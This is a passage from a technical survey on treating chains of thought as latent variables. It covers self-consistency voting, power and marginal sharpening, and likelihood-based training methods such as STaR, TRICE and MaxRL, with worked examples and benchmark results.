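Flan-PaLM fits the reply best. Google had trained it on chains of thought for the same kinds of problems, and changing the examples in the prompt made little difference, even when their chains were irrelevant.

### Examples against a bare instruction

If the examples only indicate what kind of text to write, a model that already produces that kind of text shouldn't need them. In Kojima's 2022 experiments they still helped, with eight worked examples beating "Let's think step by step" by 8 points on GSM8K. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reused Wang's invalid arithmetic examples with ChatGPT and GPT-4. Accuracy was almost the same as with valid examples, and GPT-4 still scored 89.5%.

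*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) compared worked examples with a bare instruction on mathematics problems and found that the examples no longer improved the reasoning of strong models. They mainly matched the answer's format to what people expected, though they could still help weaker models. Improved examples didn't help the strong models either, since these tended to ignore the chains in the prompt. The task variable easily accounts for this, because when the question alone makes the task almost certain, examples can do little to sharpen the posterior.

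Examples can also do harm. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes reasoning models that copy steps from a worked example because the new question looks similar on the surface. One example splits the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to about 18, to make two four-digit numbers as close as possible. The new question also uses the digits 1 to 8 but concerns divisibility by 22, and the model reused the two sums of 18 without deriving them. If each digit appears once, both sums must be 18, so this case is better evidence of copying than of a wrong result. In other cases, the example contained a useful idea and the model failed to apply it. Hu's full bound gets looser when the new question differs in type from the examples, but it expresses that difference through probabilities and doesn't specifically address shared wording.

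## What does sampling many chains estimate?

A single chain is one random sample from the model's possible outputs, and it may be an unlucky one. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed sampling many chains from the same chain-of-thought prompt (up to 40 in their experiments) and returning the most common final answer. A small program extracts each answer from the text after "The answer is" and discards the rest.

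In one example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. With greedy decoding, a Google model multiplied the seven eggs she uses by the price and answered $14. Five sampled chains ended in $26, $18, $14, $18 and $18, so a majority vote gave the correct answer, $18.

### Votes and the answer marginal

At temperature 1, each sampled answer is a draw from the model's marginal distribution over answers, so an answer's share of the votes is an unbiased estimate of its marginal probability p. With N chains, the standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p) / N). In the box of pens example, the answer 15 has probability 0.60, so the standard error is about 0.16 with nine chains and 0.08 with 40.

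Wang and colleagues started from a different intuition, that a hard problem often has several routes to the right answer, while mistaken chains are less likely to end in the same answer. But they also noted that the vote can be seen as marginalizing over the chains. Dohan and colleagues then described the method as sampling chains and answers together and keeping the most common answer. Phan and colleagues called it a Monte Carlo algorithm (one that estimates a quantity from random samples) for finding the most likely answer under the marginal.

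Voting over sampled chains raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K by 17.9 points over a single greedy chain, to 74.4%, a large gain for 2022. On e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM did worse with a single chain than with direct answers (81.0% against 85.8%), but a vote over chains reached 88.4%. Searching harder for the most likely chain didn't have this effect. On the algebra questions of AQuA, a 20-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 23.6% with one beam to 16.1% with ten, while a vote over ten sampled chains scored 25.3%.

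Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its chain and answer. This scored only 59.9% on GSM8K, and they suspected that the model's probabilities were badly calibrated. In the latent-variable view, the weights may also have hurt because they count each chain's probability twice. Probable chains already turn up more often in the sample, so the weighted vote estimates Σ_T p(A, T | Q)² instead of the marginal. For the pens, that gives 0.40² = 0.16 for the wrong answer and 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.185 for the right one, a much narrower lead than under the marginal. The probabilities of long chains can differ by many orders of magnitude, so one chain may outweigh all the others.

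The votes estimate the model's marginal only at temperature 1. Wang and colleagues mostly used lower temperatures, which can change the winning answer. In the pens example, the model first chooses between the opening "4 × 3 = 12", with probability 0.75, and the opening about groups. After "4 × 3 = 12", it either stops, with probability 0.53, or goes on to add the red pens. If each choice is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 raises these probabilities to 0.90 and 0.57. The wrong answer, 12, then has probability 0.51, so a vote over enough chains will return it. This may rarely matter in practice, because PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K did not depend much on the temperature.

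### When the most probable answer is wrong

As the number of chains grows, the vote settles on the most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. With two possible answers and nine votes, the correct one wins if it gets at least five:

P(correct) = Σₖ₌₅⁹ C(9, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ

A majority vote over nine chains raises accuracy to 73% if each chain is right with probability 0.60, but lowers it to 27% if that probability is 0.40. With 25 chains, accuracy is 85% in the first case and 15% in the second.

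When there are more than two answers, the result also depends on how the wrong ones are distributed. In *Which Answers Agree?*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) give an example with 20 stored responses, eight of them correct, where nine of the 20 are drawn at random for a vote. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong responses all give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if each gives a different answer. A model's accuracy on single chains therefore doesn't determine how much it gains from voting.

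Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, express the condition as a vote margin, the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. They show that if the margin is positive and there are m possible answers, the error after b votes is at most

(m − 1) × e^(−bs), with s = −ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)

where p₁ is the probability of the correct answer and p₂ that of the runner-up. For the pens, s is about 0.02, and the bound guarantees an error below 1% only after 226 votes. If the correct answer had a probability of just 0.30 but the other 14 answers had 0.05 each, 66 votes would be enough. When a wrong answer leads, a matching bound shows that the chance of a correct result shrinks exponentially with the number of votes.

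Negative margins seem to be common on difficult problems. Li and Long sampled nine chains for each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A wrong answer beat the right one on 28.4% of the problems for GPT-4.1 mini and on 27.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. For each model, the right answer appeared at least once but lost on 6.6% of all problems. Nine chains estimate the margin only roughly, and some of those losses must be due to chance, since even an answer with probability 0.60 can lose a nine-chain vote. Li and Long also cut chains off at 1,024 tokens, which may have stopped some that would have reached the right answer.

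Extra chains are wasted on questions where the margin is negative or already large. Li and Long therefore sampled a few chains per question first, then gave more to the questions with a small positive margin. On 659 GSM8K problems, Qwen made 42 errors with an average of 8.21 chains per problem, compared with 44 errors with nine chains for every problem. When the target average was five chains, the method did worse than an even split because the initial samples used most of the budget.

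In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna found that voting hurt two small models on most GPQA Diamond questions. Even so, 64 votes raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama 3 8B, and the largest gains were bigger than the largest losses. Voting can lower accuracy by at most 15 points on a question where the right answer has probability 0.15, but it can raise accuracy by up to 60 points where the right answer has probability 0.40 and is the most likely answer.

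Agreement among the chains didn't identify the questions on which voting was reliable. Wang and colleagues had found that agreement and accuracy were highly correlated on GSM8K, but on GPQA Diamond, when at least three quarters of Qwen's chains agreed, their shared answer was right only 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than when fewer than half of its chains agreed. Bahuguna also tried stopping early whenever the first eight chains mostly agreed. This reduced the number of chains by about a third but didn't improve accuracy.

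The same study gives some evidence that the randomness comes from sampling the chain rather than from sampling the answer after it. Even when one of Qwen's chains disagreed with the majority, the model typically gave that chain's answer odds of at least 780 million to one over the next option. So p(A | Q, T) was close to 0 or 1 for this model, as Phan and colleagues assume. Sampling several answers after the same chain would therefore nearly always repeat the same answer, so a vote needs entirely new chains.

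### Power sampling

A vote requires answers that a program can compare. Two correct computer programs may differ in every line, so each receives a single vote. Power sampling, which Karan and Du introduced in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), needs no comparison because it returns only one output. It draws that output from a sharpened version of the model's distribution:

π_α(T, A | Q) = p(T, A | Q)^α / Z

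Here α is greater than 1 (the standard setting is 4), and Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible outputs. Raising the probabilities to the power α gives outputs that were already probable a larger share of the total probability.

*Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) points out that sampling from the power distribution differs from sampling at temperature 1/α, which sharpens and rescales the probabilities separately at every token. In the pens example, the chain about five groups has a probability of 0.25. With α = 4, its probability falls to 0.09 under the power distribution but to 0.01 at a temperature of 1/4, because the model then almost always chooses the other opening.

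Power sampling favours the most likely chain, even if another answer has a higher total probability. In the pens example, the fourth powers of the chain probabilities are 0.0256 for the chain that ends in 12, and 0.0150 and 0.0039 for the two that end in 15. The probability of the wrong answer, 12, rises from 0.40 to 0.58 because the two correct chains are raised to the power separately instead of being added together first.

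Z is another sum over all possible texts, so nobody can compute it. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings method, which requires only ratios of probabilities. The sampler generates an output, picks a point in it, generates a new ending from there and either accepts or rejects the change. In the simplest version, the unmodified model generates the new ending, and the sampler accepts it with probability min(1, (p_new / p_old)^(α−1)). With α = 4, the sampler would accept a change from a chain of probability 0.40 to one of 0.25 about 24% of the time. After many such steps, the outputs approximately follow the power distribution.

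Karan and Du report that one output produced this way is about as accurate as one from a model trained with reinforcement learning. Their method involves no training, but it is slow. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends many partial outputs in parallel and periodically copies the promising ones, which gives comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

A later test was less favourable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied power sampling to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without reasoning training, on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the 30 problems from 2025, accuracy rose from 9.6% with ordinary sampling to 13.8%, about the same as greedy decoding. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, it stayed at 10.0%, below greedy decoding's 11.1%. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.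 Repeated text is predictable and therefore very probable, which may be why sharpening encourages it.

Evaluations of power sampling usually measure the accuracy of one output, or whether at least one of several is correct. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) notes that the second measure doesn't show how probability is spread over the answers. Repeated samples can include a correct chain even when their most common answer is wrong.

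### Marginal sharpening

Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, argue that power sampling sharpens the wrong distribution. They keep the exponent but apply it after summing over chains:

p_α(A | Q) = p(A | Q)^α / Σ_A′ p(A′ | Q)^α

In the pens example, α = 4 gives weights of 0.60⁴ = 0.1296 for 15 and 0.40⁴ = 0.0256 for 12, which normalize to a probability of 0.84 for the right answer, 15. As α grows, the probability of returning the most probable answer approaches 1, as it does when a vote uses more chains. Marginal sharpening therefore fails, like voting, when the most probable answer is wrong.

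The formula still contains the intractable sum over chains, now raised to a power. If the exponent is a whole number K, we can multiply out the K copies of the sum:

p(A | Q)^K = (Σ_T p(T | Q) × p(A | Q, T))^K

= Σ_{T₁, …, T_K} Πᵢ p(Tᵢ | Q) × p(A | Q, Tᵢ)

= E[Πᵢ p(A | Q, Tᵢ)]

The second line has one term for every way of choosing K chains. The product of the factors p(Tᵢ | Q) is the probability of drawing those chains independently, so the whole expression is an average over K sampled chains. If each chain determines its answer, the expression is the probability that K independent chains all end in A.

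For K = 2, the correct answer to the pens question gets 0.35² + 0.25² + 2 × 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.36. Power sampling with α = 2 includes only the two squares, which add up to 0.185. It omits the remaining 0.175, which comes from pairs in which two different chains reach the same answer.

One could draw K chains repeatedly until they all agreed, but with K = 32 this would almost never happen. Arzhantsev and colleagues use a cheaper approximation. Their decoder first samples K × S chains in S groups of K, and stops each one where the answer should begin. It then writes one answer for all of them, token by token:

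1. For each possible next token, it multiplies the probabilities that the K chains in a group give to that token.
2. It averages these products over the groups, and gives more weight to groups whose chains made the answer so far probable.
3. It rescales the results to add up to 1, draws a token and appends it to the answer after every chain.

An exact method would also have to account for how well each token allows the rest of the answer to continue, which the decoder does not do. To see whether this matters, the researchers ran a more computationally intensive version with a correction on programming problems. Of 62 pairs of programs, 41 were identical, 15 differed only in names or imports, and the other six used the same logic.

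For short answers, the decoder behaves much like a majority vote. Suppose 19 of 32 chains end in 15 and 13 end in 12, and each chain makes its own answer e²⁰ times as probable as the other. With all 32 chains in one group, the product favours 15 by a factor of e^(20 × (19 − 13)) = e¹²⁰, so the decoder is practically certain to return the majority answer.

Arzhantsev and colleagues compared the methods on three Qwen3 reasoning models with a limit of 8,192 tokens. HumanEval+ contains short Python functions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming contest problems. In this comparison, marginal sharpening used eight groups of four chains, so it and the vote each used 32 chains.

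| Accuracy (%) | One sample | Power sampling | Vote over 32 chains | Marginal sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, MATH-500 | 80.6 | 76.2 | 92.0 | 90.4 |
| 1.7B, HumanEval+ | 72.2 | 71.3 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
| 1.7B, LiveCodeBench | 22.7 | 23.4 | 22.9 | 26.9 |
| 4B, MATH-500 | 70.9 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 84.2 |
| 4B, HumanEval+ | 84.3 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
| 4B, LiveCodeBench | 26.6 | 30.3 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
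| 8B, MATH-500 | 84.5 | – | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| 8B, HumanEval+ | 84.0 | – | 85.4 | 86.0 |
| 8B, LiveCodeBench | 29.6 | – | 30.9 | 34.9 |

Voting was best on mathematics, where a program can recognize equivalent answers, and marginal sharpening was best on code. Power sampling did worse than a single ordinary sample on MATH-500. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the paper gives its accuracy as 69.4% in one place and 64.8% in another. With the largest model, power sampling took more than four hours per prompt and did not finish. On HumanEval+ with the 4-billion-parameter model, it took 115 minutes per problem, and marginal sharpening took three.

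The advantage over power sampling is less clear on LiveCodeBench. The 4-billion-parameter model's lead there is only 0.6 points, and with a limit of 4,096 tokens, power sampling is ahead, 21.7% to 20.0%.

The token limit also complicates the comparison with single samples. The 4-billion-parameter model's single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 29.2% to 70.9% as the limit increased from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, so many of its chains must have been cut off at the lower limit. With 32 chains, some are likely to finish. Part of the gain from voting and marginal sharpening probably comes from this higher chance of getting a finished chain, rather than from averaging over different lines of reasoning.

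Marginal sharpening, like voting, compares answers as exact strings, so it treats two programs that do the same thing as different answers if their text differs. Its advantage on code more likely comes from using each chain's whole distribution over answers. A vote counts only the program sampled after each chain, but that chain may also give a high probability to a program sampled after another chain.

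### Likelihood and length

An alternative to voting is to sample several chains and keep the one with the highest probability. Wang and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-3, and it improved accuracy much less than a vote over the same number of samples. One problem is that a chain's probability is a product of numbers below 1, so every additional step lowers it.

Richardson, Feng and colleagues illustrate this in *CoTs as Tractable Probabilistic Programs* by asking a Llama model whether a sea kayak would fit into a normal car. They had the model write more than one line of reasoning in a single reply. The three-step case for "no" is that a kayak is 14 to 18 feet long, most cars have 6 to 8 feet of space inside, and so it won't fit. The two-step case for "yes" is that some cars have roof racks, so it will.

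| Answer | Step likelihoods | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.839, 0.990, 0.951 | 0.79 | 0.924 |
| Yes | 0.921, 0.920 | 0.85 | 0.920 |

The steps for "no" are slightly more probable on average, but "yes" has the higher product. In general, let chain 1 have n₁ steps with a mean log-likelihood of ℓ₁, and chain 2 have n₂ steps with a mean of ℓ₂. The total log-likelihoods are n₁ℓ₁ and n₂ℓ₂. Both are negative, so chain 1 has the higher likelihood only if

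n₁ / n₂ < |ℓ₂| / |ℓ₁|

For the kayak, the left side is 1.5 and the right side about 1.05, so the longer chain loses.

Voting avoids this problem because it counts a chain's answer regardless of the chain's wording. Suppose a long argument has ten equally probable wordings. Each has only a tenth of the argument's probability and will rank low on its own, but a sampled chain with any of the ten wordings counts as a full vote for the answer.

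Richardson and colleagues use the example to motivate Copper, a small Python-like language in which a chain becomes a probabilistic program. Each step is a variable that is true with a given probability, "if" statements show which steps depend on which, and the program returns an answer or raises an error. One of their programs is about whether the members of the band The Police could make lawful arrests. Its three steps have probabilities of 0.86, 0.96 and 0.53, so it returns "no" with probability 0.86 × 0.96 × 0.53 ≈ 0.44 and raises an error otherwise. Copper can also compute how much that probability would change if a step became more or less likely.

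Copper translates such programs into logical formulas and computes their probabilities exactly. This doesn't make the full sum over chains easier, because a program covers only the chains that someone has put into it. Also, the probability that a model writes a sentence isn't the probability that the sentence is true. A true statement may be unlikely to be written because there are many other ways to phrase it.

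To reduce the length effect, Copper allows other ways of combining steps, such as averaging their log-odds, and can include the model's stated confidence. Richardson and colleagues propose prompting the model for several answers, with a confidence and the reasoning for each. A Copper program then combines these by Bayes' rule. They describe their case studies as ongoing and report no benchmark accuracy. In early experiments, overturning these programs' answers took larger changes to the step probabilities than overturning the answers of programs that use likelihood alone.

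## What does the view contribute to training?

Voting and sharpening leave the model's distribution over chains unchanged, while training changes it. Collections of questions with correct answers are easy to find, but chains written by people are expensive. Phan and colleagues therefore treat the chains as missing data and train the model to make the correct answers probable, whichever chains lead to them.

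### The gradient of the answer marginal

Maximum likelihood means choosing the network's weights so that the observed data are as probable as possible. For one question and its answer, the quantity to increase is

log p(A | Q) = log Σ_T p(T | Q) × p(A | Q, T)

The logarithm turns a product of probabilities over many training examples into a sum. Training follows the gradient, written ∇, which lists how fast a quantity changes with each weight.

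If each chain determines its answer, p(A | Q, T) is fixed at 1 or 0 and only p(T | Q) depends on the weights. The derivative of log f is the derivative of f divided by f, so

∇ log p(A | Q) = Σ_T p(A | Q, T) × ∇p(T | Q) / p(A | Q)

By the same rule, ∇p(T | Q) equals p(T | Q) × ∇ log p(T | Q). Substituting this gives

∇ log p(A | Q) = Σ_T [p(T | Q) × p(A | Q, T) / p(A | Q)] × ∇ log p(T | Q)

= Σ_T p(T | Q, A) × ∇ log p(T | Q)

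The expression in square brackets is the posterior over chains, by Bayes' rule, so the gradient is an average over chains drawn from that posterior. If we could sample such chains, we could fine-tune the model on them as if a person had written them.

For the pens, the known answer is 15, and the posterior probabilities of the three chains are 0, 0.58 and 0.42. If the model has one adjustable score per chain and turns the scores into probabilities at temperature 1, the gradient for each score is the posterior minus the prior, or −0.40, +0.23 and +0.17. Training lowers the score of the chain that forgets the red pens and raises the scores of the two correct chains.

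The formula gives credit to any chain that ends in the right answer, even if the reasoning is wrong. In one of Phan's examples, loquats are the cheapest of three fruits and plums cost less than apples. The trained model wrote that apples cost less than loquats, which contradicts the question, and still chose the correct option.

Expectation-maximization (EM) is the standard method for missing data. Suppose nobody knows what share of the coins in a bag is biased. In the expectation step, a statistician uses the current estimate of that share to count a coin that has landed heads once as 0.31 of a biased coin and 0.69 of a fair one. The maximization step re-estimates the share from the fractional counts of many coins, and the two steps repeat. For chains of thought, the expectation step finds the posterior over chains under the current weights, and the maximization step fine-tunes the model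 on chains in proportion to their posterior probabilities. If both steps are exact, no round can lower the likelihood.

### STaR and the questions it neglects

An early training loop of this kind is the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced in *STaR* (2022). Each round has four steps:

1. The model sees about ten worked examples and writes one chain and answer for every training question, with greedy decoding.
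2. A program keeps the chains that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the prompt reveals the correct answer and asks for a chain again. The program keeps the new chain if it ends in that answer, and deletes the hint.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on all the chains kept, and the next round starts with the new model.

One question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. The hinted version has the word "CORRECT" next to the option "grocery cart", and the model has to explain that choice. Without such hints, the loop stalls once the model can't solve any new training questions, because it learns nothing from the questions it fails.

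Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. It reached 72.5% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, 12.5 points more than when fine-tuned on answers alone, and close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. On additions of up to five digits, it reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% when trained without chains.

Drawing chains and keeping only those with the right answer samples from the posterior, so steps 1 and 2 approximate the expectation step, and step 4 is the maximization step. The approximation is rough because greedy decoding returns one chain instead of a random draw, and the hinted chains come from a different distribution.

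Zelikman and colleagues also wrote the model as a sum over chains, but they derived their method from a different objective, the expected number of correct answers. For one question, this is simply p, the pass rate. Phan and colleagues point out what follows from the choice:

∇p = p × ∇ log p

When the model solves a question once in a hundred attempts, the question's gradient is only a hundredth of what it would be under maximum likelihood. The model can therefore learn little from hard questions. STaR drops a question from a round entirely if neither attempt produces a correct answer.

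Phan and colleagues found another problem when they ran their own version of STaR. The model trained for many steps on the same chains and nearly memorized them, so greedy decoding was likely to reproduce them in the next round. By the end, the method had no correct chain for about a fifth of the GSM8K training questions.

### TRICE, one stored chain at a time

Phan and colleagues designed their own method, TRICE, to follow the gradient of log p. Since nobody can sample from the posterior directly, the method keeps one chain in memory for each question and updates it during training:

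1. Before training, the model writes an initial chain for every question.
2. At each training step, the current model writes a new chain for every question in a small batch.
3. If the new chain ends in the correct answer, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored chain stays.
4. The update makes the stored chains more probable and skips questions that still have no correct chain.

Step 3 is a case of the Metropolis–Hastings method, which power sampling also uses. The new chain comes from p(T | Q), so the acceptance probability simplifies to p(A | Q, T) for the new chain divided by its value for the old chain, capped at 1. When the old chain is correct, this ratio is 1 for a correct new chain and 0 for a wrong one.

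A stored chain lasts for 1/p attempts on average, where p is the question's pass rate. That is fewer than two attempts for the pens question and a hundred for a question with a pass rate of 0.01. The hard question continues to contribute to training because its old chain still gets full weight. This introduces some bias, since the model has changed and the chain may no longer be typical of what it would write.

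The method also learns from wrong chains through a control variate, a quantity with an average of zero that is subtracted from an estimate to make it less noisy. Here it is β × ∇ log p(T′ | Q), where T′ is the new chain and β is the share of correct new chains among the other questions in the batch. Its average is zero because the probabilities of all chains always add up to 1.

Suppose β is 0.9. If the new chain is correct, it is also the stored chain, and its weight in the update falls from 1 to 0.1. If it is wrong, the update raises the probability of the stored chain with weight 1 and lowers that of the new chain with weight 0.9. A model that is nearly always right therefore makes mostly small updates, with large ones after its rare mistakes, and the gradient noise shrinks toward zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

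Phan and colleagues tested TRICE in 2023 on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They left the network's weights alone and trained only a sequence of vectors placed before the question, a technique called prompt tuning. These are the results on GSM8K:

| Training method | Accuracy (%), greedy decoding | Accuracy (%), vote over 40 chains | Training questions with a correct chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
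| Answers only | 19.4 | – | – |
| STaR | 53.5 | 60.1 | 80.2 |
| Human-written chains | 58.6 | 73.8 | – |
| TRICE without control variate | 72.8 | 81.5 | 98.9 |
| TRICE | 74.7 | 82.3 | 98.8 |
| TRICE, starting from human-written examples | 77.7 | 86.6 | 98.4 |
| Rejection sampling | 77.9 | 87.0 | – |

The model learned more from its own chains than from human ones. Phan and colleagues suggest that training on human chains mostly teaches style, because it takes far more information to specify how someone words an argument than to specify the argument.

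Rejection sampling did better than TRICE on GSM8K, although the TRICE paper's summary lists it among the methods that TRICE outperforms. Rejection sampling draws four new chains per question, averages the gradients of the correct ones and stores none of them. It used a quarter as many questions per step to keep the compute equal. TRICE reached high accuracy on the training questions much faster, but this advantage did not carry over to the test questions. The two methods also used different learning rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of TRICE's memory. Both methods approximate the same average over correct chains, so rejection sampling's success is as much evidence for training with the likelihood gradient as TRICE's is.

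TRICE did outperform the other methods on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks, most of which had only 150 training examples. Its average accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 64.6% for rejection sampling, 62.0% for STaR and 70.4% for training on answers alone. The benefit of learning chains was therefore small unless TRICE started from human-written examples, which raised its accuracy to 76.7%.

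### A guide that pasted in the answer

It seems more efficient to train a second network, a guide, that takes the question and answer and generates chains leading to that answer. Reweighted wake-sleep, an older method for latent-variable models, does this. The guide q(T | Q, A) samples several chains, and each gets the weight p(A, T | Q) / q(T | Q, A), which corrects for the difference between the guide and the model. Both networks then train on the chains in proportion to these weights.

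When Phan and colleagues tried this, the chains became shorter and shorter until some runs produced none. The weight of a correct chain is a product of one ratio per token. These ratios are usually a little below 1, and rare large values balance them out on average, but a small sample tends to miss them. If the ratio were typically 0.98, a chain of 50 tokens would have a weight of 0.36 and one of 200 tokens a weight of 0.02. Short chains therefore tended to receive more weight, and the networks learned to write even shorter ones.

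Careful tuning sometimes avoided this collapse, but then the guide learned a shortcut. In one example, Josh buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. Like the model, the guide generated reasoning that ended with Josh losing $10,000, but it then gave the correct answer of $70,000.

The researchers measured the difference between the guide and the model with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It was about 0.61 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) over the reasoning, where the two wrote nearly the same text, but 42.5 nats over the final answer, so the guide typically gave its answer text about 3 × 10¹⁸ times the probability that the model did. The guide had not learned to reason backwards from the answer. Hints also caused a milder problem when Phan and colleagues used hinted chains to fill TRICE's initial memory on GSM8K, as training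 was slower and the results were worse.

### Reinforcement learning as a first approximation

Reasoning models learn from problems with checkable answers. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0, the expected reward is the pass rate p, while maximum likelihood would increase log p. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, connect the two through the standard series for the logarithm:

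log p = log(1 − (1 − p)) = −Σₖ (1 − p)ᵏ / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k independent chains all fail. One minus this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of the k chains succeeds. The gradient is therefore

∇ log p = ∇ pass@1 + ½ ∇ pass@2 + ⅓ ∇ pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The later terms reward the model for solving a problem even occasionally, and they matter most when p is small.

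The corresponding algorithm, MaxRL, is closely related to REINFORCE, the basic method of this type. Both draw N chains for a question and add up the gradients of the K correct ones. The only difference is that REINFORCE divides the sum by N, while MaxRL divides it by K. Tajwar and colleagues prove that dividing by K gives, on average, exactly the first N terms of the series. In REINFORCE, drawing more chains only reduces noise, but in MaxRL it also brings the objective closer to maximum likelihood.

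All these methods multiply ∇p by a weight that depends on the pass rate p. GRPO, a widely used method, divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of chains, which gives a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)). For MaxRL with N chains, the weight is (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ) / p.

| Weight on ∇p | Pass rate 0.01 | Pass rate 0.5 | Pass rate 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10 | 2 | 10 |
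| MaxRL with 4 chains | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| MaxRL with 16 chains | 15 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Maximum likelihood | 100 | 2 | 1.0 |

With 16 chains per question, MaxRL is still far from maximum likelihood on the hardest questions, and the model learns nothing from a question when all 16 chains fail.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues describe GRPO as biased toward easy questions, although in the table it gives hard ones ten times the weight that expected reward does. They measure GRPO against the maximum-likelihood gradient, ∇ log p, which is the average gradient over correct chains, while the table measures it against the gradient of expected reward, ∇p. Relative to maximum likelihood, GRPO's weight is √(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.1 at a pass rate of 0.01 and about 10 at 0.99.

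Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where the exact likelihood is easy to compute. With enough samples, MaxRL closely followed exact maximum-likelihood training, while REINFORCE hardly improved from its low starting accuracy. When they then trained small networks to solve mazes, expected-reward training with 128 attempts per maze did worse than MaxRL with four, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16.

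The gains were smaller for language models. On GSM8K, MaxRL improved a 360-million-parameter model more slowly than the other methods at first, but overtook them after about 30 passes through the data and ended higher. The largest test used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL's accuracy on single attempts was similar to GRPO's or better. In seven of eight comparisons, MaxRL was also more likely than both GRPO and the untrained model to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts. It matched GRPO on this measure with 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts, provided that a perfect checker picked out the correct one.

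Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, argues that maximum likelihood is a useful reference point but need not be the best objective. He studies weights p^(−γ), where γ = 0 gives expected reward, γ = 1 gives maximum likelihood, and larger values favour hard questions even more. If one of 32 chains is correct, expected reward multiplies that chain's gradient by 1/32, maximum likelihood by 1, and γ = 2 by 16.5. A large update based on a single chain is noisy, and the extra emphasis may be wasted if the question hardly responds to training. The best γ therefore depends on the noise, the questions and the measure of success. Zheng supports this with mathematics and constructed examples, not with trained language models.

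### Lower bounds on the likelihood

The methods above need a program that can recognize correct answers. Tang, Wang and Munos (2025), in *Learning to chain-of-thought with Jensen's evidence lower bound*, avoid this by using the probability that the model gives to a reference answer after each chain. Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

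log p(A | Q) ≥ Σ_T p(T | Q) × log p(A | Q, T)

The right side is easy to estimate from sampled chains, and raising it raises a lower bound on the likelihood. The bound's gradient has two parts. One makes a chain more probable the better it predicts the reference answer, and the other trains the model to give that answer after the chain.

The lower bound can be loose. In the version of the pens example where the model answers 15 one time in ten after the first chain, the marginal probability of 15 is 0.64, but the bound is 0.40 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.92, which corresponds to a probability of 0.40. Averaging p(A | Q, T) over two sampled chains before taking the logarithm raises the corresponding probability to 0.52, and it approaches 0.64 as the number of chains grows.

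Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3 models on competition mathematics with four chains per update. The version that averages before taking the logarithm was about as accurate on test problems as reinforcement learning with an answer checker. With 70 billion parameters, it reached about 70%, modestly ahead of reinforcement learning. But the bound counts only the exact text of the reference answer as correct, so "pi" and "3.1415926" are treated as different answers. A good checker is more flexible, and Tang and colleagues recommend their method mainly for problems without one, such as those with long answers.

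Zhou, Liu and colleagues returned to the idea of a guide that sees the answer. Their bound, known as the evidence lower bound, is

log p(A | Q) ≥ Σ_T q(T | Q, A) × log p(A | Q, T) − KL(q(T | Q, A) ‖ p(T | Q))

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the guide and the model, which penalizes chains the model would be unlikely to generate. The two sides are equal when the guide matches the posterior.

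Their guide also tended to take shortcuts, such as leaking the answer into the chain. They therefore trained it on chains that the model had written without seeing the answer, weighted by how often each chain led to a correct answer. To keep long chains from getting too little weight, they replaced the product of token ratios with their geometric mean. In the earlier example, every chain would then have a weight of 0.98, whatever its length.

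Starting from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, this method averaged 55.7% on five mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset, whose chains came from stronger reasoning models, gave 51.4%. The method also added chains written by the guide, but accuracy was only 48.2% when the guide wasn't given the answer, so the extra chains alone don't explain the gain.

### The same objectives without a latent variable

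Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive most of these training objectives without mentioning latent variables. They treat the whole response as one text y and let C be the set of responses that a checker accepts. The pass rate is the total probability of C, and

∇ log p(C | Q) = average of ∇ log p(y | Q) over responses y in C

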